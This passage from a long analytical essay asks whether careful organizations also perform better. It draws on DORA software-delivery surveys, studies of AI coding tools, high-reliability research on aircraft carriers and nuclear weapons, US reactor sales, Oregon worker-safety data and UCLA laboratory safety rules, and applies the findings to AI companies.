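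The profiles also show that stability is a poor guide to achievement. Stable teams that are slow or have little impact account for 32 percent of respondents, nearly as many as fast and stable teams. People in the "constrained by process" group work on reliable systems, but inefficient procedures consume their effort.

The profiles offer more support for the idea that unstable teams are slow. DORA describes three of the seven profiles as unstable, and none of those three as having high throughput. The closest is the legacy bottleneck group, which releases regular updates but gets little value from them. However, a profile is an average, so any group could include teams that are both fast and unstable.

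DORA says the "high impact, low cadence" teams demonstrate that "speed without stability" is dangerous, but two pages earlier it describes the same teams as low in throughput. Because these teams are slow as well as unstable, they aren't evidence of what happens to teams that are fast but unstable.

These teams have very unstable systems, yet their members report top-level productivity and strong products. They seem to be competent engineers despite their frequent failures. They make up only 7 percent of respondents, but even a few strong teams that are careless would disprove the idea that no careless organization can be strong. However, their work may be unusually difficult, and they may fail often despite taking care.

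### Culture as a common cause

Good management might explain why some teams are both fast and stable, and DORA has looked for a similar explanation in organizational culture. In 2014 its researchers borrowed a typology from the sociologist Ron Westrum, who had found that an organization's culture helped predict safety in health care. Westrum distinguished three kinds of organization, largely by how they handle information and bad news.

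Suppose a programmer finds a serious fault the night before a release. In what Westrum called a pathological organization, people use information to gain power and punish whoever brings bad news, so the programmer has good reason to keep quiet. In a bureaucratic organization, the programmer can file a report, but it may sit with a department that considers the fault somebody else's job. In a generative organization, people care most about the shared task, so they want to hear about the fault and ask what allowed it to happen rather than whom to blame.

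Puppet Labs asked respondents about their workplace culture and found that it was among the best predictors of both how well they delivered software and how well the whole organization did. This suggests one way care and competence could have the same source. The habits that expose a fault before it hurts somebody also help engineers learn why their system is slow, or that nobody wants the feature they are building.

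Westrum's work also suggests that a team's culture may affect people outside it, because when a hospital ignores bad news, patients suffer most. But Westrum's evidence came from health care and DORA's from software. To show that the same culture makes organizations careful with both their own work and outsiders, a study would have to measure both in the same organizations and find that they are correlated.

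The direction of causation is also unclear. Puppet Labs found signs that success improves stability, and suggested that successful companies are less likely to make sudden, unreasonable demands of their engineers. People may also speak more openly when things are going well. The report predicts that rivals will overtake pathological organizations "sooner or later", but a single survey can't show whether they do.

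The same survey found that a common precaution, requiring an outside board to approve each change before release, slowed teams down a great deal and barely reduced the number of failed changes. Teams whose members reviewed one another's code did better. A team that drops its approval board is therefore not necessarily careless. But this result concerns failures of the software in use, so it does not show whether outside review is worthwhile when its purpose is to protect people whom the engineers have no reason to think about.

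### How far to trust the surveys

DORA relies on people's own estimates, and the same person reports a team's change fail rate, speed, culture and product success. Somebody who is proud of the team may answer every question generously, and somebody who is miserable may answer them all harshly. Either habit would create a correlation between speed and stability even if the two were unrelated.

Engineers can also be badly wrong about their own speed, and a survey would record only what they believe. DORA cites a trial by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, in which software developers took 19 percent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster.

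The way DORA recruits respondents could also bias its results. It finds most of them through blog posts, emails, social media and word of mouth, then uses paid panels to reach groups that would otherwise be missing. The 2025 survey had 4,867 respondents, but even a large sample can be unrepresentative. People who follow DORA are probably more interested in good software practice than the average programmer, and the worst-run teams may hardly appear at all. The sponsors also have a commercial interest in the findings, since Puppet sold automation and Google Cloud sells the computing services that many of these teams use.

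Each survey covers a single moment, which makes it hard to tell cause from effect. Fast releases might make teams more stable, stable systems might let them release faster, or good managers might cause both. DORA tries to address this by stating its assumptions about what causes what, adjusting for factors such as experience and resources, and using statistical methods that require stronger evidence for large effects. These are sensible steps, but they can't correct for a cause that nobody measured.

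It is also somewhat circular to call a group "high performers" because its members are fast and stable, and then report that high performers are fast and stable. When an interviewer raised this in *Inside Look at State of DevOps Report*, published on DevOps.com, Alanna Brown of Puppet Labs agreed that the performance measure was "a bit circular" but defended it as a reasonable approximation, since organizations care about what it measures. The method did not guarantee that a large group would do well on everything, so finding one is still informative. But ratios between the best and worst groups exaggerate how closely speed and stability go together across all teams.

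To its credit, DORA has kept revising its measures and has published results that didn't fit its own account. *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics* (Harvey, 2026) describes the failed correlation of 2014 and the reshuffling of 2024. The surveys make it reasonable to believe that many fast teams are also reliable and that the very worst teams tend to be both slow and unreliable. They do not establish how strong the relationship is, or that taking more care would make a typical team faster.

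### Do AI coding tools let undisciplined teams go fast?

AI coding tools can help a team write more code without making the team more careful. If speed depends on discipline, these tools should give a careless team little lasting benefit.

In 2024, DORA estimated that a 25 percent increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5 percent lower throughput and 7.2 percent lower stability. This was surprising because people who relied more on AI also reported better documentation, better code and faster reviews. DORA's best guess was that AI made it easy to write a lot of code at once, which led to larger releases that were slower and more likely to fail.

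The result for throughput reversed a year later. In the 2025 survey, 90 percent of respondents used AI at work, and those who had adopted it more fully reported higher throughput than similar people who had adopted it less. They still reported higher instability, too. DORA charts these effects without giving exact figures. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that the gains associated with using more AI were "decidedly an improvement", though not a huge one. DORA had changed how it measured the effects since 2024, so subtracting one year's estimates from the other's would be a mistake.

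This result weakens the case that speed requires care. Most of the practices DORA recommends are supposed to improve both speed and stability, but greater use of AI was associated with faster delivery and more failures. DORA also checked whether failures matter less when a team can repair them quickly, and found no sign that AI reduced the harm. Unstable delivery was still associated with worse products and more burnout, which DORA warns can cancel out the gains in throughput.

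DORA calls AI an "amplifier" that magnifies the strengths of good organizations and the problems of bad ones. Kim's foreword describes two companies that fit this idea. At Adidas, teams that could test and release their work independently reported productivity gains of 20 to 30 percent, while teams tied to a slow central business system saw little or no benefit. At Booking.com, the benefits came after the company trained programmers to give their AI tools better instructions and context. These examples suggest that badly organized teams gain less from AI, but they come from managers' accounts of company pilots, and a team tied to a slow system isn't necessarily careless.

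Records of programmers' work avoid some of the problems of surveys. He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, studied open-source projects on GitHub, whose code and history anyone can inspect. They found 806 projects that had adopted Cursor, a code editor with an AI assistant that can change many files, run commands and test its own work, and matched them with 1,380 similar projects that had not. They compared how the two groups changed over the same months, so that a general rise or fall in activity would not look like an effect of Cursor.

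In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have. After two months, the gain had disappeared. Averaged over the whole period after adoption, they added 28.6 percent more lines, but the number of commits did not change significantly.

The decline in quality lasted longer. An automated checker found 30.3 percent more possible faults and security problems in the adopters' code. The code's complexity, a measure of how hard it is to follow, rose by 41.6 percent. By contrast, programmers in DORA's 2024 survey reported slightly less trouble with complex code as they used more AI. They were using different and mostly earlier tools, so both results could be right, but the difference is another reason to be wary of programmers' impressions.

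Much of the increase in warnings came from the projects having more code. Once He and colleagues accounted for project size, Cursor had no separate effect on warnings, so in that respect a team using it was like any other team that writes code faster than it can check it. Cursor still increased complexity by about 9 percent after the same adjustment.

The study also gives unusually direct evidence of repair work. When a project's code became more complex or gathered more warnings, its programmers tended to add less code the following month. The estimated coefficient for complexity is −0.718 on a logarithmic scale, which means that doubling the complexity multiplies later output by 2 to the power −0.718, or about 0.61. That is a fall of 39 percent. The same calculation gives a fall of about a third when warnings double. (He and colleagues give falls of 64.5 and 50.3 percent, but those figures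 are the increases needed to get back to the starting point.)

Neglect therefore did reduce later output, but by too little to explain why the speed gain vanished. By the same formula, the 41.6 percent rise in complexity would lower later output by about 22 percent. Complexity would have had to rise roughly fourfold to cancel out Cursor's boost. He and colleagues think many programmers tried the tool with enthusiasm, became frustrated and stopped using it.

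The results for heavier users support this explanation and make the overall result less comforting. In months when programmers were still adjusting their Cursor settings, a sign that they were actively using it, the increase in speed persisted and the decline in quality was larger than average. Those may simply have been busy months. But it looks as if a project could have both higher speed and lower quality for at least as long as the study lasted, several months for most projects.

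These results may not apply to companies, because the typical project had only three contributors, and volunteers can drop a tool whenever it annoys them. Counting lines of code also treats long-winded code as more output. The warnings came from inspecting the code, so they don't measure how often the software failed in use. Neither He and colleagues nor DORA followed careless and careful teams as separate groups, starting before they adopted AI. That would be the most direct test of whether the tools help undisciplined teams go fast.

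AI tools have also improved since these studies, which used data from no later than August 2025. DX, a company that sells tools for measuring software teams, reported in *AI in engineering* (2026) that AI was writing more than half of the code that programmers merged by the second quarter of 2026. It found that programmers were saving more time with AI every quarter, but also that concerns were growing about the size of changes, programmers' confidence in them and how often they failed. Checking all this code evidently remains a problem, although better tools may yet solve it if AI becomes as good at reviewing and repairing code as it is at writing it.

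The evidence so far suggests that AI lets a team go faster without taking more care, at least for a while. The lack of care later causes failures and makes the code harder to change. It is not clear that these problems come soon enough, or are serious enough, to make a careless team slower than it would have been without AI.

### Failures that the team never has to fix

All of these studies are about internal carelessness. DORA counts a change as a failure if it causes trouble in use and somebody has to repair it, so software that works as intended but harms people doesn't count. Volkswagen's cheating software could have had a change fail rate of zero, because it worked and nobody at the company wanted to remove it. A social media company's new recommendation system would also count as a successful release if it kept people clicking but made them miserable.

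Security comes closest to an exception, since a break-in can hurt customers more than it hurts the company that failed to prevent it. In 2016, high performers spent 50 percent less time fixing security problems than low performers did. Puppet and DORA attribute this to building security into daily work, which is plausible, but a team can also spend little time fixing security problems because it doesn't look for them.

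If an AI company stopped testing its models for dangerous capabilities, its lead time would get shorter. Its change fail rate would stay the same unless the danger became obvious soon after release, so the company would have improved by DORA's measures.

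## Do organizations that avoid disasters also perform better?

Some organizations have run hazardous operations, such as aircraft carriers and nuclear power plants, for decades with very few serious accidents. Researchers call them high-reliability organizations. A software team can usually release a faulty change and repair it an hour later, but these organizations can't learn by letting things break, because one mistake may kill people or destroy the ship or plant. They are an obvious place to look for a link between care and competence, since they seem to have both.

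### Carriers and control rooms

In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, set out to learn how some organizations avoid disasters. They first studied US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and Pacific Gas & Electric's electricity grid, and later added the company's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant.

Aircraft carriers were the biggest puzzle. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) report that almost all of a carrier's crew changed about every 40 months, and half the officers left each year. A senior officer told them to imagine San Francisco airport with only one short, rocking runway, wet with salt water and oil and scattered with live bombs. The staff would be 20-year-olds, half of whom had never seen an airplane up close.

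When a jet lands on a carrier, its hook catches a cable stretched across the deck, and machines below control how hard the cables pull. Separate teams of sailors set four of these machines by hand for each plane's weight and speed. Too strong a setting can tear out the hook, and too weak a setting lets the plane roll off the deck into the sea. To catch mistakes, people in two other places repeated the settings, and as many as a dozen listened for anything that sounded wrong. By April 1987, planes had landed on the carrier Enterprise 250,000 times, which took about a million settings. No recorded error in those settings had caused the loss of a plane.

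Air traffic controllers worked more calmly. They had long training, careful selection and stable teams, and they kept aircraft at least five miles apart, which left a large safety margin. La Porte and a colleague, Paula Consolini, also saw the chain of command loosen when traffic was heavy. Other controllers gathered around a colleague's screen to watch for trouble, and supervisors helped instead of giving orders.

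Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe of the University of Michigan distilled this research into five principles in their book *Managing the Unexpected* (2001), which brought it to a much wider audience of managers:

- Preoccupation with failure means treating every small error as a sign that something larger may be wrong. When a sailor on the carrier Carl Vinson reported losing a tool on deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in, the ship sent all its airborne planes to land elsewhere until somebody found it. The next day, the ship held a ceremony to commend the sailor.
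- Reluctance to simplify means keeping more than one explanation alive. Paul Schulman, who studied Diablo Canyon, found that its staff held different theories of how the plant might behave and valued the disagreement as a protection against overconfidence.
- Sensitivity to operations means watching what is happening now, as the people listening in on carrier landings did.
- Commitment to resilience means preparing to recover from surprises. Most carrier officers could do several jobs besides their own, and many units worked below capacity so that they could take over from one that failed.
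- Deference to expertise means letting whoever knows most about a problem decide what to do. The lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck had a duty to stop flights on seeing a danger, and nobody punished a false alarm.

### Why this looks like good news

Most of these habits should help an organization do its job as well as keep it safe. A crew that catches a wrong setting saves the pilot and the plane, and keeps the deck open for the next landing. Parking aircraft well also serves both purposes. One of the Berkeley researchers tried it on the scale model the crew used for planning, and jammed the deck so badly that a real crew would have had to push a plane overboard to clear it. A crew that couldn't coordinate well enough to be safe could hardly have flown at all.

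This is the strongest form of the repair-work argument, because the organization immediately suffers from its own mistakes. It also fits Westrum's idea that organizations that welcome bad news perform better.

But the same research describes many trade-offs between safety and performance. The search for the tool stopped flight operations. The five-mile rule limits how many planes can use a piece of sky. Rochlin and colleagues write that carrying fewer aircraft and spare parts would have made a carrier much less dangerous to run, but the Navy carried as many as it could because a ship with fewer planes is a weaker weapon. They add that people generally judge a combat organization's competence by how far it can push this trade-off. The best crews could therefore fly more planes at a given level of danger, but even they would have been safer flying fewer.

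### The trouble with studying successes

The Berkeley group chose its cases because they had succeeded. That was reasonable for researchers asking how such success was possible at all, but it makes it hard to tell which habits matter. Even if every carrier with a good record has a dozen people listening in on landings, carriers with bad records might have just as many. Rochlin and colleagues did anticipate a comparison with the Soviet Union's first large carrier, which was then being fitted out. It had a more rigid hierarchy and less training on the job, and they expected it to lose lives while its crew learned. But a single new carrier would have been a poor test, because it would have lacked the US Navy's decades of practice as well as its habits.

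Even the successes were less clear-cut than the list of principles suggests. The Enterprise, despite its impressive landing record, had recently run aground on a rock off San Diego. Rochlin and colleagues thought a difficult exercise that combined two usually separate ones might have been partly to blame. They also mention that the Navy kept no record of wrong landing settings that somebody corrected in time, which is surprising for an organization supposedly preoccupied with failure. Without that record, nobody could say how often the crew had relied on the last person to notice the error.

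Reliability was also expensive. A carrier leaving the shipyard spent many weeks learning to handle individual aircraft on deck, and many more learning to handle them in large numbers. The researchers followed one ship whose training the Navy had shortened by only two weeks to save money. The crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise, with visibly higher risks to people and equipment. They got through the exercise, but only after the referees changed how they evaluated them. Few companies in a competitive market could keep so many people in training for so long, or would have an outside authority checking whether they were ready.

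The first chapter of *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book about the original project, adds that the units the researchers visited were not necessarily typical of their organizations, and that all of them had taken many years to become so reliable. They could lose that reliability much faster. In 2001, the US submarine Greeneville surfaced under a Japanese training ship and sank it, killing nine people. According to APSF (2003), the newsletter of an anesthesia safety foundation, crew members with relevant information had not questioned their captain, and the submarine went from high reliability to low within hours. A team's good record is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave under a different commander or a tighter schedule.

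### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow had already given a reason to doubt that any set of habits would be enough. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984) grew out of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, so the operators believed it was shut. Their other instruments seemed to show too much water in the system, so they cut back the emergency cooling that the reactor needed. Part of the core melted.

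Perrow argued that two features make such accidents inevitable. A system has interactive complexity if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody foresaw. It has tight coupling if trouble in one part spreads before people can step in, because there is little slack and no easy substitute. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department rarely disrupts the others. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so sooner or later several small failures will combine into a large one. Adding safety devices may not help, since each device is one more part that can interact with the others.

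Perrow also thought that managers of such systems face contradictory demands. People on the spot need to use their own judgment, because the systems are too complex for anyone at the top to understand every surprise. But everyone also needs to follow central orders at once, because tight coupling leaves no time for discussion. He argued that an organization can't do both, and that some technologies, including nuclear power, are therefore not worth their risks however well people run them.

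The Berkeley researchers had a good answer to this part of the argument from their observations of aircraft carriers. A carrier is formally a strict hierarchy, but during flight operations its crew behaved almost as equals, and rank settled only the rare dispute they could not resolve themselves. La Porte and Consolini discussed this in their 1991 article "Working in Practice but Not in Theory".

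The political scientist Scott Sagan then tested the two schools against each other in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose the safety record of US nuclear weapons, which looked like a hard case for Perrow because the military had money, discipline, constant training and strong reasons to be careful, and no weapon had ever gone off by accident. But Sagan found a long series of near-misses behind that record. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, a wiring fault set off the wrong alarm, the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The planes were already moving when an officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

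In another of Sagan's cases, a backup added to the danger. In 1968, the United States kept a nuclear-armed bomber circling near Thule, Greenland, partly to check whether the radar station there was still standing if commanders lost contact with it. The bomber caught fire and crashed a few miles away. If it had hit the station, commanders might have lost contact with both the radar and the bomber, just as they would have in a Soviet attack.

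Sagan concluded that the evidence fit Perrow's theory better. He also doubted the military had learned as much as it should have from these events, because the people who knew about them had reasons to play them down. La Porte and Rochlin objected in 1994 that Sagan had made them sound more optimistic than they were. They had said only that some organizations had far fewer accidents than theory predicted, not that good organization could abolish accidents, and they wanted to know how those organizations did it.

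Part of the dispute is about how rare accidents must be. Rochlin and colleagues put the rate of serious uncorrected errors in landing settings at about one in a million. A carrier made some 30,000 to 40,000 settings in a typical deployment, which implies one serious error in roughly 30 deployments. That rate is superb for a ship that can survive losing a plane, but it would be alarming if a single error could start a nuclear war.

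Sagan's cases are more worrying for anyone who hopes that reckless teams are weaker. The US Air Force was extremely competent at its task of being ready to strike back at a moment's notice. Keeping armed bombers in the air made it better at that task but also created more chances for an accident. Most of the potential victims were outsiders, whereas in the most encouraging high-reliability research, such as the work on flight decks, the people making the mistakes were also exposed to the consequences.

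### Software firms that sold shares to the public

Few studies of high reliability measure any kind of performance other than avoiding accidents. Vogus and Welbourne (2003), in *Structuring for high reliability*, tried to fill this gap by studying American software companies that went public between 1993 and 1996. These companies were young and short of cash, and often depended on a single customer. Vogus and Welbourne reasoned that a small mistake could ruin such a firm, much as it could destroy a plane on an aircraft carrier, so the firm should benefit from habits similar to those of a carrier's crew.

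The researchers started with 269 firms, of which 184 were still trading independently three years later. Each had published a prospectus, the document the law requires before a company sells shares. Trained readers recorded from each prospectus whether the firm mentioned training, whether it used temporary workers or contractors, and how it rated its relations with its employees. The researchers then counted the patents each firm applied for over the next three years and later received.

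Firms that mentioned training could expect about twice as many patents as similar firms that did not, and firms that used temporary workers could expect nearly three times as many. Firms with "excellent" employee relations could expect an estimated 11 times as many patents as firms with "satisfactory" ones, though only about 11 of the 184 firms called theirs excellent. All these estimates leave out firms that would never try to patent anything.

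The financial results were much weaker. Vogus and Welbourne predicted that the three practices would lead to more patents, which would then raise the share price. But neither training nor the use of temporary workers had any detectable effect on share prices three years later, and firms with excellent employee relations tended to have lower share prices. Patents were only weakly linked to share prices. The paper's summary mentions this link and presents the results as consistent with the theory, but the body reports no support for the prediction about financial performance.

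Even the patent results are weak evidence of how careful firms are. Vogus and Welbourne believed that the three practices worked by making firms more alert in the way Weick and Sutcliffe describe, but they did not measure alertness. They also moved far from the original idea of reliability by redefining it as the ability to keep innovating, so a reckless firm full of inventive contractors would have scored well. They point out that untrained temporary workers have contributed to serious accidents in mining, construction and the chemical industry, but in software they treated hiring temporary workers as a strength because skilled contractors brought in new ideas.

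Survival may be a fairer test than patents of a theory about fragile firms. In a rough check on all 269 companies, an otherwise average firm that emphasized training had a 93 percent chance of remaining in the sample, compared with 80 percent for the average firm. The other two practices made no difference. However, the check counted a profitable takeover as a failure, just like a bankruptcy.

Vogus and Welbourne cite a more direct study by Casey Ichniowski and colleagues (1997), which found that teamwork, job rotation, training and regular sharing of information made steel production lines more reliable. A line that runs without stopping produces more steel, so reliability and output were nearly the same thing in this case. But Vogus and Welbourne acknowledge that high-reliability organizations usually give up efficiency to be reliable, and that constant alertness is wasteful where conditions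 rarely change. Together, these points suggest that high reliability helps performance mainly when small failures are expensive for the organization itself.

### When utilities sold half their reactors

American nuclear power offers the best test of that idea. Until the late 1990s, regulated utilities owned all the country's reactors. State officials set electricity prices so that a utility could recover its costs and earn a return on its investment. If a reactor broke down, the utility could run a more expensive plant instead and usually pass the extra cost on to its customers. Many states then opened their electricity markets to competition. Between 1999 and 2007, utilities sold 48 of the 103 reactors to independent companies, which earned money only when their reactors ran.

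A nuclear plant loses a lot of money when it shuts down, because uranium is cheap compared with the electricity it produces and the plant needs most of its staff whether or not it is running. Picker notes in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry* that an extra hour of operation was worth about $120,000 in profit to a typical plant, so a week's shutdown would cost about $20 million.

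The rule for repair work shows why this might make an owner more careful. Suppose replacing a worn pump early costs $300,000 and removes a 2 percent chance of a week's shutdown, which would cost $20 million. The expected loss from waiting is $400,000, so an owner that bears the whole loss will replace the pump. A utility that can pass half of the loss on to its customers expects to lose only $200,000, so it will save money by waiting. The sales made failures cost more for the people who could prevent them, without changing the reactors.

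Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, measured how the output of nuclear reactors changed after they were sold. Like the study of Cursor, they used difference-in-differences, which compares the changes in two groups. Suppose the sold reactors go from 80 percent of their maximum output before the sale to 92 percent afterwards, while unsold reactors go from 84 to 86 percent over the same years. The sold reactors gained 12 points and the others 2, so the estimated effect of the sale is 10 points. Comparing changes also removes the effect of lasting differences between the groups, such as reactor design.

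The actual estimate was also about 10 percentage points, with most of the gain coming from shorter outages. The extra electricity was worth about $2.5 billion a year. *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation* (Karney, 2019) repeated the analysis with more years of data, and the result held up.

The sold reactors had performed unusually badly before they were sold, which could have exaggerated the gain. Between 1996 and 1998, ten American reactors were out of service for a year or more after inspectors found dozens of safety problems at several plants, and utilities later sold seven of the ten. Some of those reactors might have recovered under any owner. Davis and Wolfram got similar results when they left out the reactors with long outages, so the outages do not seem to explain the improvement. They do show that safety and output were closely connected in this industry,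 because a regulator could keep a neglected plant closed for more than a year.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, used the same method to study safety and concluded that it had improved after the sales, although critics had expected the new owners to cut corners. The sold reactors had fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions by the regulator, and fewer initiating events, which are unplanned changes in power that indicate a malfunction. Their workers also received less radiation. Safety improved even though the reactors ran for longer, which left more hours in which something could go wrong. Hausman suspects that the prospect of lost profits led the new owners to improve management and maintenance, which helped both safety and output.

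These events are rare, so the estimates were noisy. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, later corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods behind such findings. They found that a sale had a much smaller and less certain effect on initiating events, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*, but the evidence that safety improved is clearly weaker than the evidence that output did. Lei and Tsai did not find that the sales made reactors less safe, so it is still reasonable to believe that the new owners got much more electricity out of them with no visible loss of safety.

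Initiating events are also an imperfect measure for this purpose. An emergency shutdown counts against a plant's safety record and stops it from producing electricity, so preventing one improves both safety and output. The fires, enforcement actions and radiation doses are better evidence of a wider improvement, because a plant can have a small fire or expose a worker to radiation and keep running.

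The sales changed the owners and what they earned, and any changes in precautions came afterwards. The episode is therefore good evidence that safety and output can rise together when the owner pays for lapses. It is weaker evidence that the extra care caused the extra output, since better managers could have produced both. The profit motive was also not the only thing that mattered. Benson (2019) found in *Unbundling the Atom* that American reactors were considerably more reliable than those in other rich countries, including some that had opened their electricity markets earlier.

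Oversight may partly explain good safety records. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that American reactors that had gone through longer licensing reviews later had fewer reportable safety events. The reviews were imposed from outside and delayed the plants, so a company racing to open first would have wanted a shorter one.

Hausman notes limits to these encouraging results. Nobody can directly measure the risk of a meltdown, so Hausman assumes that it falls when smaller problems become less common. The law limits what an owner must pay after a catastrophe, which leaves the owner with too little reason to prevent one. The improvement also depended on a regulator strong enough to close unsafe plants. An owner that expected to shut a plant for good might skip repairs because there would be few future profits to protect, and the same would be true of an AI company that expected the race to end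 soon.

### Applying this to AI companies

Some people want AI developers to copy high-reliability organizations. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich argued in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018) that when an AI system does high-risk work, the people and the AI together must function as a high-reliability organization. This is advice about how people should use AI, and it gives no reason to expect the most capable developers to follow it.

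The forum essay *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies* expresses interest in the principles but uncertainty about how well they would transfer to AI research. It notes that *Managing the Unexpected* recommends many changes to an organization's culture without reporting that anyone had tried them successfully. The essay points to hospitals as a better source of evidence, because many of them have since deliberately tried to adopt the principles. Hospitals began with plenty of errors, so unlike the Berkeley group's carriers, they can show whether an ordinary organization becomes more reliable when it changes its habits.

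AI development also differs from the work the Berkeley group studied. During heavy flight operations, a carrier's crew might set the landing machines up to 1,000 times a day, so everybody knew what a normal setting sounded like and could notice a wrong one. An AI company may train only a few leading models a year, each with abilities the previous one lacked, so its staff have far less experience to compare them with. The crew also knew what a failed landing looked like, whereas experts still disagree about what the early signs of a dangerous AI system would be. That disagreement makes it hard to give junior employees the authority to stop work when they see a warning sign.

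Parts of an AI company's work resemble a power plant's. If its service goes down, customers leave, and a training run that crashes wastes expensive computing time, so a company that neglects either will probably fall behind. But a model can help a stranger make a weapon without interrupting the service. That kind of lapse would hurt an AI company as much as a safety violation hurts a reactor's owner only if someone outside the company could detect it and switch the model off.

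## Do firms that neglect safety fall behind?

The owner of a nuclear plant loses money as soon as a reactor stops, but most employers lose far less when a worker gets hurt. Suppose a warehouse worker who earns $40,000 a year falls from a badly maintained ladder and misses two weeks of work. Injuries that keep Americans off work for a week or more lower their earnings by about 20 percent for at least ten years, according to *Risk without reward*, a report from the Economic Policy Institute, a labor-leaning think tank. An average loss for this worker would be $80,000 over ten years. The report also says that compensation replaces less than a fifth of lost wages, and that between a quarter and a half of eligible workers never receive cash benefits. The worker would bear at least $64,000 of the loss, while the employer would have to find a replacement and perhaps pay more for insurance.

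Neglect of workers' safety falls between internal and external carelessness because it disrupts the firm's own work a little but mostly harms people who neither own nor run the firm. If firms that neglect safety still fall behind, there would be reason to hope that reckless teams are weaker in fields well beyond software and reactors.

### Injuries and survival in Oregon

The largest study of the question, *The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival* (Pagell, Parkinson and colleagues, 2020), found that firms that neglect safety tend to survive longer. It followed more than 100,000 organizations in Oregon from 1989 to 2014 and measured safety by disabling injury claims, which involve either a permanent disability or at least three missed days of work. Small injuries are easy to hide, so counting only serious ones reduces the risk that dishonest firms will look safe.

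Organizations with claims survived up to 56 percent longer than organizations without them. An organization that kept operating under a new owner counted as surviving. The researchers adjusted for industry, calendar time, growth, output per worker and staff turnover, some of which they could measure only indirectly. According to the Fisher College of Business' *Worker safety negatively relates to organizational survival, study finds*, most of the team had expected safe firms to last longer, because a safe workplace should attract and keep good workers.

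The 56 percent is a maximum, and the effect varied a great deal with size and age, being strongest in large, old organizations. Among organizations with more than 100 employees, having claims was associated with better survival until the claims cost just over $9 million in a single quarter, a level hardly any firm would reach. Those with fewer than 30 employees gained little or nothing. High claims costs were also more likely to shorten the lives of young, small or fast-growing firms.

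Large, established firms can best afford safety precautions, yet they also seem to gain the most from skipping them, so carelessness may not hold a rich company back. A roofing firm with 12 workers loses a twelfth of its labor when one of them breaks a leg, and a large claim might put it out of business. A firm with 5,000 workers can move somebody over from another site the same afternoon. Rosbach reports in *Older, larger companies benefit from not investing in worker safety, study finds* that the researchers blame weak regulation in part, since a firm may find it cheaper to pay small fines than to make its workplace safe.

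One reason to be careful with this result is that a firm that lives longer has more time to record a claim. Suppose every firm has a 5 percent chance of a claim each year, and claims have no effect on survival. A firm that closes after 2 years has about a 10 percent chance of having had a claim, while a firm that lasts 20 years has a 64 percent chance. If we sorted these firms by whether they had ever had a claim, the "unsafe" ones would have lived much longer, even though safety made no difference.

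The usual remedy is to update each firm's record over time and compare only firms that are still open at the same time. Pagell and colleagues cite methodological papers on this technique and on the related problem of firms that already existed when the records began. They clearly knew about the danger, but the citations alone don't show how well they dealt with it. The universities' accounts of the study don't explain how the 56 percent figure takes it into account, and University College Dublin's *Study warns that companies providing safe workplaces are 20% more likely to go under* (2020) leads with a much smaller number. For these reasons, the direction of the finding deserves more trust than its size.

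Claims are also a rough measure of carelessness. If one worker in 100 has a disabling injury each year, a firm with 10 workers has a 90 percent chance of getting through the year without a claim, even if it is careless. Luck therefore hides much of the difference between careful and careless small firms, which could be one reason the study found so little effect among them. In a large firm, more claims may mean that the firm is busy. A failing factory with half its machines idle has fewer injuries in the period before it closes. The adjustments for growth and output per worker should remove some of this effect, but probably not all.

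The data also don't show why firms with claims lasted longer. Anthony Veltri, one of the researchers, suggests in INFORMS's *New Research Suggests Safe Work Protocols Can Increase the Likelihood the Business will Fail* that firms save money on precautions and get more work out of people when there is less slack. But the study adjusted for output per worker, which should have removed much of any advantage from faster work, so lower costs would be the likelier explanation.

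The researchers go too far when they say their data refute the general idea that improving safety improves profits, because they compared different firms and measured survival rather than profit. Some of them had previously found businesses that became both safer and more competitive, and they now regard such businesses as exceptions.

The Oregon study is good evidence that the market does not reliably remove firms that hurt their workers, but it gives little information about those firms' engineering ability. The main limitation is that firms can survive for reasons other than engineering competence. For example, a cement works can last 60 years because it owns the only quarry in the county.

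### Stricter rules in chemistry laboratories

Published research is a better measure of technical ability than survival, and a fatal accident let economists study how it changes when laboratories take new precautions. On December 29, 2008, Sheharbano Sangji, a research assistant at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), was drawing a highly flammable liquid into a syringe when the plunger came out. Her sweater caught fire, and she died of her burns 18 days later. She was not wearing a protective lab coat. State investigators concluded that the university's safety office knew staff in virtually all of its laboratories routinely worked without one, so the laboratories were careless in the sense used here.

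UCLA then became much stricter. It carried out about 1,100 safety inspections in 2008 and 4,500 in 2012. Attendance at safety classes rose from 3,327 in 2007 to 21,789 in 2012. Prosecutors brought criminal charges against the professor who ran the laboratory, the first such case over laboratory safety. A 2012 settlement committed the whole University of California system to stricter practices.

In a survey by UCLA and the journal *Nature*, a fifth of the scientists who responded said safety rules had hurt their productivity. Galasso, Luo and Zhu (2023), in *Laboratory Safety and Research Productivity*, tested this claim on 592 University of California chemistry laboratories between 2004 and 2017. They compared 512 "wet" laboratories, which handle chemicals or biological materials, with 80 "dry" ones, which do theory and computation. The dry laboratories served as the comparison group in a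 difference-in-differences analysis, like those of the reactor sales, because the new rules hardly affected them.

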